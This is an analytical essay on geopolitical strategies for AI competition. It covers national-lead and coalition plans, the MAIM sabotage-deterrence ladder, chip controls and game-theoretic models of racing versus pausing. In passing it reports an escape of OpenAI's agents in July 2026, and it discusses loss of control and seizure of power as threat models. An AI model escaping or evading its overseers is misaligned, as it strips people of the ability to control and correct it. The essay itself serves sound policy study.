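In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead. Its members would secure the supply of chips, expand quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his passage on what would follow. The coalition would use "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated, until even the coalition's strongest opponents would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

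The coalition would be safer than a tight race because its rivals would eventually stop racing. It would also control more of the chip supply chain than the United States does alone, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines for producing them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar club, centered on a joint project of the United States and its allies, that would reward good regulation with access to chips.

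Amodei's plan depends on China accepting the coalition's final offer of wealth in return for help in spreading democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could reasonably conclude that accepting would mean giving up power. An agreement limited to safety would require much smaller concessions from China.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the whole approach is contrary to American national security interests, whatever one's political preferences. His main reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that won the race might have nothing it could safely bargain with. Amodei has never treated safety as a minor matter, and by late 2026 he was also calling for limits on the pace of development.

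### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The third strategy aims to stop anybody from getting decisively ahead. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China into attacking it. Satellites could easily spot the site, and a large fraction of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to fear both the project's success, which would leave China at America's mercy, and its failure, which might release an uncontrollable system. The United States would have the same reasons to fear a Chinese project.

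Each side would therefore threaten to disable any project by the other that looked like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The threatened actions form a ladder:

1. Spies learn what a rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training runs, so that the finished system performs badly.
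3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power stations.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal relies on attack being much easier than defence. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still betray it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they recognise it. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Governments could also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs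 consumer services.

Safety comes from delay, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hold back. It also has reason to accept inspections that protect its ordinary AI industry. The standoff is supposed to end in a slow transition to more powerful AI, in which countries supervise the work jointly, tolerate little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. Threats would then lead to something close to cooperative steering. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not believe countries can reach that outcome by promising to stop, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

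The strategy depends on a state being able to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this would last. Better algorithms and chips may eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. If laboratories became very hard to hack, governments could only threaten missile strikes, and one might attack a nuclear power because of a mistaken report. Both sides also have to understand the arrangement before it can restrain them. Secret sabotage delays a rival but does not deter it if the rival blames its failed training run on bad luck.

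The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises the more basic objection that deterrence works when a government fears punishment more than losing. A government that expects to lose its sovereignty if it loses an AI race may fear losing more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because a race might be just as likely as deterrence to end in nuclear war, and even a temporary delay would give researchers and governments time.

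Deterrence also conflicts with the plan for a national lead, so a government could not fully pursue both. Aschenbrenner wants to secure laboratories against all foreign states, but MAIM only works if those states can penetrate them. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and recommend protecting laboratories against terrorists and insiders but not against the most capable states.

### Chips as the main lever

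All three strategies involve controls on chips. Deterrence uses them mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, while the other two use them to slow a rival. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Controlling chips also matters because AI depends heavily on computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests.

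The US has restricted chip sales to China through licences since October 2022. Smugglers can get around the restrictions by buying chips legally in one country and moving them to another. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a register of every high-end chip, more inspectors, and chips that use signal delays to establish which country they are in. Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

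The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. This is only one company's forecast, but it suggests roughly what a complete cut-off might do. But Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

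China can also make up for some of what it lacks. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a Chinese-made Huawei chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip, a gap that a determined government could cover by spending more. He also noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, which matters because power could limit the largest data centres more than chips do.

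The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In early December the gap was still a matter of months. Four years of controls have not kept Chinese laboratories far behind, though without them the gap might be smaller or gone. The seven-month estimate is also inexact, because it leaves out models that companies keep for their own use.

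Countries differ in how many copies of a model they can run, as well as in how good their best models are, and the number of copies depends on chips. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country with five times as many chips has, roughly speaking, five times as many researchers. Export controls could then matter much more than they have so far.

### What China says it wants

In 2017, China's State Council published a national plan for AI that aimed, among other things, "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" (quoted in a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019). The plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025, the State Council followed it with the "AI Plus" initiative, which focuses on using AI in industry, science, public services and daily life. The initiative aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70%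 penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

These documents describe a country that wants to lead, but they set no goal of reaching superintelligence before the United States and using it to dominate others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little evidence of such a race in China's public statements or conduct. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgment that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that benefit from the story because they can use fear of China to argue against regulation.

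But published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. Aschenbrenner's argument also does not require China to be racing already. He expects its government to make an extraordinary effort once it understands what AGI would mean for national power, and he compares China's position in 2024 to Google's when ChatGPT appeared. He could still be right, perhaps partly because American officials keep talking about a race.

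### Can a lead be held, and would it give lasting power?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect leads to shrink. Pushing the frontier forward may take ever more computing power, while followers can learn from the leader's published models, train their own systems on its outputs or steal its weights. They put AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, where five means protection against the best-equipped states. Security could improve, especially with AI's help, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that shutting out a superpower might take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on.

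Supporters of a lead can answer that an intelligence explosion would change this. If each generation of AI builds the next in weeks, a follower that is six months behind may fall further behind every day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. This is a good reply, but it does not rule out the case Aschenbrenner hopes for, in which the process is fast and the leader still controls it.

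A lead also has to be large enough to decide a conflict. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one that has only today's systems, yet have no decisive advantage over a rival one or two generations behind. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as a comparison. If AI compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress at the old pace, which is about the lead the US-led coalition had over Iraq. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as before, and factories would have to turn the new designs into weapons just as quickly.

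Aschenbrenner replies that superhuman hacking might cripple an opponent's forces without any new factories. Nobody can rule this out, but the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. A country with the lead in AI would have to be very confident that Fearon was wrong before relying on its advantage against a nuclear power.

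### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A government that is ahead in AI can use its lead either to make its AI safer or to extend its military advantage. If it pauses development for six months, its rivals get six months closer. The people who most wanted to win will have to decide that the lead is large enough for a pause, probably without knowing exactly how large it is. The current gap between American and Chinese AI systems is also shorter than many of the pauses in Bostrom's models.

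Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Both objections concern particular leaders, but a national-lead strategy depends on whoever is in office at the critical moment, so the fact that a better government might behave differently offers little reassurance.

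Racing may also limit how much safety developers can achieve. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails. Some dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely. For example, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control of their own institutions. Laws, treaties and public debate are the main remedies for such dangers, and faster AI does not speed these up much.

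Those who favour a national lead are right that researchers learn a lot from studying advanced systems, and that AI may soon do much of the safety work. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause rests on similar reasoning, but it depends on actually pausing, which racing makes harder.

### Would rivals wait?

A rival that expects to lose permanently has a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that AI would provoke such an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks like ordinary computing. They think this could change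 if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Stronger evidence that the winner of an AI race will dominate everyone else gives the loser more reason to strike first, which complicates the case for racing. If the evidence is weak, an attack is less likely, but so is the dominance that would make winning worthwhile. Racing works best if the leader is certain of its coming advantage and its rival is unaware of it, which is less likely when governments publish their plans for winning.

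None of this settles what to do about a rival that will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it unrealistic. They think a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also argued in 2025 that no true race was under way, since governments were investing little and many leading models were openly available. Low government spending is weak evidence when private companies spend so much. Still, a government that assumes its rival will race regardless may itself cause a race.

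### National and cooperative strategies compared

| | National strategies | Cooperative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast until the leader chooses to slow down; deterrence could delay everyone | As fast as the parties agree, though agreement itself takes time |
| Safety | Depends on the leader's skill and restraint, or on threats that do not escalate | Depends on sound rules and on detecting cheats |
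| Power | Goes to the leader and its allies, or stays balanced under deterrence | Shared among the parties, who may exclude others |
| Who bears the risk | Everyone, though one government or a few make the choices | Everyone, with more governments having a say |

A state can begin a national strategy alone, and the strategy does not leave it exposed if a partner cheats. But the greatest dangers fall largely on people who had no part in choosing the strategy. The effects of losing control of AI would cross borders, and a war over AI could begin in Taiwan. A government can combine a national strategy with cooperation by using its lead or its control over chips to obtain an agreement. A government that expects its lead to shrink has reason to open negotiations early.

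## When rivals race and when they hold back

When a government opens negotiations, it and its rival each have to guess how the other will respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes such guesses explicit. The analyst lists the players, their options and the value each player places on every outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium may still leave every player worse off than an outcome they could have reached together. Bostrom's single chooser could wait for as long as waiting made the launch safer, but a player with a rival also has to consider how waiting affects who wins.

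### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

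A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, the teams are about equally able, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

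Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, which is worth s × e/μ per unit of safety given up. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More rivals increase the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the danger of its own system. More hostility also increases the risk because losing is worse.

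Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. When μ is 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
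| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because teams can use it to work out when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose if it is cautious. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The runner-up can overtake the leader if it cuts safety below the leader's level by more than that gap. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when the leader's safety level, s, equals the gap divided by the level of hostility, e. With full hostility (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

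Both rules have exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that cut corners.

Later models suggest that the warning about information applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker of two states sometimes wins. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. Unless a small lead is nearly decisive, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. *Safety Not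 Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait and learn before they deploy a technology. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader gambles on deploying early, and the danger falls if that laggard draws level. In the same model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone.

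### A worked example with two states

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than that, and the choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on how much worse. Suppose two equally capable states each decide once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. Each racing state independently creates a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Each state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

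- **Both pause.** There is no risk, and the state wins half the time: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- **It races alone.** There is an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C.
- **It pauses while its rival races.** The risk is the same but the state seldom wins: 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C.
- **Both race.** Both systems have to be safe, which has a chance of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The result is 0.5 × 0.7225 − 0.2775C, or about 0.361 − 0.2775C.

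If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.765 − 0.15C > 0.5, which holds when C is below about 1.77. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.2775C > 0.085 − 0.15C, which holds when C is below about 2.17.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | −0.065 | 0.084 |
| C = 2 | 0.500 | 0.465 | −0.215 | −0.194 |
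| C = 3 | 0.500 | 0.315 | −0.365 | −0.471 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.084 each, when they could have had 0.5 each by holding back. A promise to pause helps little here, because a state that believed the other's promise would still want to race.

When C is 2, the rivals are in a trust dilemma. Each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only out of fear that the other will race. Pausing raises a state's payoff by 0.035 if its rival also pauses and lowers it by about 0.021 if the rival races, so a state should pause if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above roughly 38%. This threshold changes quickly within the narrow band of C values, and at C = 1.8 it is about 90%.

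When C is 3, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Even a state that expects its rival to race will pause, because racing too would add a second source of danger.

C = 2 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is twice as bad as going from victory to defeat. Anyone who considers the end of humanity many times worse than losing to China, or to the United States, would pause in this example without a treaty. But the cut-offs are this low only because each racer brings a 15% risk. If leaders believe the risk is 5%, the trust dilemma occurs at values of C from about 7.1 to 7.5, and if they believe it is 1%, from about 39.1 to 39.5.

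### When the laggard races and the leader pauses

Real rivals are seldom equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use four variables to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. The first is the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. The third is C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. The fourth is σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less reliably a lead or a decision to race brings victory.

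Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses takes no risk, and that a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess, though a survey of opinions cannot measure the risk.

They find four possible "worlds":

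| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause, because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win |
| Preemption | Both race, each fearing the other's victory more than the catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The prisoner's dilemma is one part of Preemption, which is most common when the two states are close. For equal states, their formulas give these cut-offs:

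| | Both can settle on a pause if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The trust dilemma covers a much wider range here than in the worked example because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, the worked example's trust dilemma would run from a C of about 2 to almost 22. A state that paused while its rival raced would reduce the risk only from 15% to 13.5%, since the rival would probably win and its system would be just as dangerous as before. In the original example, the same decision reduces the risk from about 28% to 15%. So whether states need to trust each other depends a great deal on whether a second racer adds to the danger, which it probably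 does. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that systems can do damage before anybody has won.

In Subversion, a large lead gives the leader little reason to race and the laggard a strong one. Suppose W is 1 and σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 95% of the time if both paused. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to about 19% by racing alone. Under the formulas, the leader then pauses even if C is zero, because it will probably win anyway and racing would mainly endanger its own victory. The laggard races unless C is above about 3.9. Opponents of an American pause fear that China would do something close to this. The leader could try to get the laggard to hold back by offering something in return. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares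 other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, though when the prize is large this works only for certain sizes of gap.

Roussel and colleagues believe that states are raising their estimates of C, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the founding of government safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread but weaker evidence of what governments will do, since much of it predates the United States' 2025 plan for "winning the race." Leaders who take AI more seriously may also raise their estimates of W, which would make a moratorium less likely.

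### Racing and pacing over time

If rivals choose only once between racing and pausing, they can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two competitors that can adjust their speed continuously. The competitors are firms that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

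The model has these parts:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The more capable firm sets the frontier.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. It stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations.
3. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it there is a hazard rate, which may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
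4. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other advance along the safety threshold at speed g, so they run no risk. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it.

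Whether racing or lasting joint pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to keep racing from the threshold. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Invented figures make the cut-offs easier to follow. Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

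If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains extra growth of 0.5 × (30% − 20%), or 5% a year. When the hazard is lower than 5% a year, both firms expect more profit from racing than from pacing together, so they have no cooperation problem to solve. Racing is still dangerous for the rest of society, because a hazard of 4% a year means about an 86% chance of disaster within 50 years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any account of public losses.

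The upper cut-off is 0.5 × 30%, or 15% a year. It applies to a firm that has a small lead, is level with the safety threshold and expects its rival to race regardless. By slowing to the pace of safety, the leader avoids danger until the rival catches up but gives up 15% a year in growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15% a year. When the hazard is between 5% and 15%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down if the other will keep racing.

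Faster safety work helps here too. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cut-offs would fall to 2% and 6%, because racing would give a firm less extra capability. A hazard of 10% a year, which previously allowed either pattern, would rule out the racing pattern.

Even firms that follow the pacing pattern keep racing if capabilities are already too far above the safety threshold, because they would give up too much growth by pausing and the danger would continue while they waited. An agreement that two firms would willingly keep today might therefore be against their interests after a few more years of racing.

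### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A developer can use a new model internally before its rivals know it exists. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible, and begins to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed delay. If both firms are pacing and one secretly goes to full speed, the other still sees only older models and continues at the agreed pace. When it finds out, it starts racing too, but by then the cheater has built up a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but the delay gives the cheater a period of higher profit before the punishment begins, and the cheater keeps its lead afterwards.

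In the middle region, pacing is therefore possible only if the delay is short enough. With the invented figures above and a discount rate of 15% a year, the longest tolerable delay is about one year if the hazard is 6% a year and almost six years if it is 10%. Below the lower cut-off, pacing is impossible however short the delay. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cut-off, pacing is possible with any delay. Racing together remains possible at every level of hazard, because the delay stops either firm from quickly showing the other that it has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress.

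Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, but they consider a different kind of information. Their teams learn who is ahead and then make a single choice, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch their rivals and react. Two governments might do well to tell each other promptly when they speed up or slow down, while saying less about exactly how close the race is, though in practice reporting one would reveal a good deal about the other.

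### Is the real situation a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, but argue that anyone who believes both should want to avoid the race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. The second is that states are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

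The advantage would be decisive only if military capability advanced too quickly for other states to keep up and superintelligence overcame nuclear deterrence. Those conditions also raise the risk of a preventive attack, loss of control and a seizure of power at home, because a system that could defeat another superpower would alarm rivals and could overpower the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

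Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. If p is the chance that its rival will cooperate, a state should cooperate when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which holds for any p above one in nine. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The inference is sound for these payoffs, but they chose the payoffs to illustrate the point. In the worked example, the trust required at C = 1.8 was 90%.

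Another of their examples shows why a state that fears catastrophe may still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the 20% chance to below 10%, but not to zero.

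Some evidence suggests that the people building AI see their situation as a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A candid person who thought he was in a prisoner's dilemma would have said no. But it is easy to say yes in public when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

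Katzke and Futerman's argument is more persuasive against people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and decide everything than against those who expect a gradual advantage from using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could pursue this advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but by late 2026 that looked doubtful because the companies closest to automating AI research were also selling their models to the public.

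For the race to be a trust dilemma, each state must also prefer a joint pause to racing while its rival holds back. It is not enough that a race between two states would be terrible for both, since that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. A government would not prefer a joint pause if it were confident that it could control superintelligence and finish building it before anyone could attack.

### Leaders who see the danger differently

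The two states in the worked example agree about the risk. Suppose instead that C is 10 for both, but one government believes each racer brings a 15% risk and the other believes it is 1%. Whatever its rival does, the first will pause and the second will race. Both choices are rational, and more trust in its rival's promises would not change the second government's choice unless it also changed its mind about the technology.

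Leaders also differ over values. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which, taken literally, makes C negative. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, took the opposite extreme. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

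*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within one government may think about uncertainty differently. A state trying to guess its rival's estimate of the danger may not know whose estimate will count.

Doubt about a rival's judgment can be enough to cause a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The model considers a situation so dangerous that both would stop at once if they were sure of each other. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other's rationality:

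- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

Quicker detection does not always help. A firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each may prefer to stop second. At intermediate levels of trust, improving monitoring can first destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. A modest improvement could therefore do harm unless the firms also agreed to stop on a fixed date.

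### More players, and players of different kinds

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to hold back. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of showing restraint, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which developers who are all trying to be responsible disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. The researchers also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

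Few of those programmes could have afforded to build a frontier system in 2026, so a two-state model is a better approximation than the number of programmes would imply. Having more competitors also does less harm if they can all see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when two competing firms observe each other perfectly and know each other to be rational, they go no further than a definite level of capability, and they note that the reasoning extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops at that level knows that the next will see it and stop too, and so on until the last has no reason to continue. This no longer holds if firms have poor information or if even one developer is reckless.

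Firms and states also want different things. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms gain when the whole industry advances, which is why they race if the hazard is low. States competing for military power gain much less from advancing together, because what matters is their relative strength. In the model's terms, β is then close to α and the lower cut-off is close to zero, so pacing is possible even when the hazard is small, which favours cooperation between states. But a state that falls behind may lose its independence, whereas a firm would lose customers. If this makes α very large, the upper cut-off rises and a race remains possible even when the hazard is high. States can also threaten to sabotage each other's projects, a possibility that none of these models includes.

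A state is also less likely than a firm to act as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces a presidential election every four years, and may choose what helps it stay in power over what is best for the country in the long run. Companies can influence that choice. However, a government can set rules for all the developers in its territory, so that they need not fear a domestic competitor will press on when they slow down. If two governments both did this, the contest among many firms would become one between the two governments. Each would then need to know how dangerous the other thought racing was.

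## Dialogue, shared assessments and incident warnings

In the lightest form of cooperation, states compare their views on the danger of an AI race, try to agree on the facts and warn each other when something goes wrong. They can do this without signing a treaty, slowing down, admitting inspectors or giving up a lead. States can therefore take part without much trust in their rivals, but taking part may not change what they do.

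### What each part is for

A shared scientific assessment is meant to narrow disagreement about risk. In the worked example of two states, the government that put the risk from each racer at only 1% would race whatever its rival promised. Evidence that raised its estimate to 5% would make it pause.

Shared assessments have a Cold War precedent. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test nuclear weapons in secret. They agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land-based stations could detect most tests, and negotiations on a test ban opened that autumn. New American data then suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the 1963 treaty did not ban them. AI experts have a harder task because they have no instrument that measures the chance of losing control of a system nobody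 has built yet.

Dialogue between officials should reveal intentions. Each side can explain which of the other's projects worry it, what its own projects are for and who would make decisions in a crisis. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more selfish argument from former officials, who think safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can hope to learn the same about the United States, so both governments have reason to attend but also to say little.

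An incident channel is a standing line for governments to quickly tell each other about accidents that might look like attacks. It requires less goodwill than a dialogue, because even enemies usually want to avoid a war that neither intended.

### A hypothetical break-in

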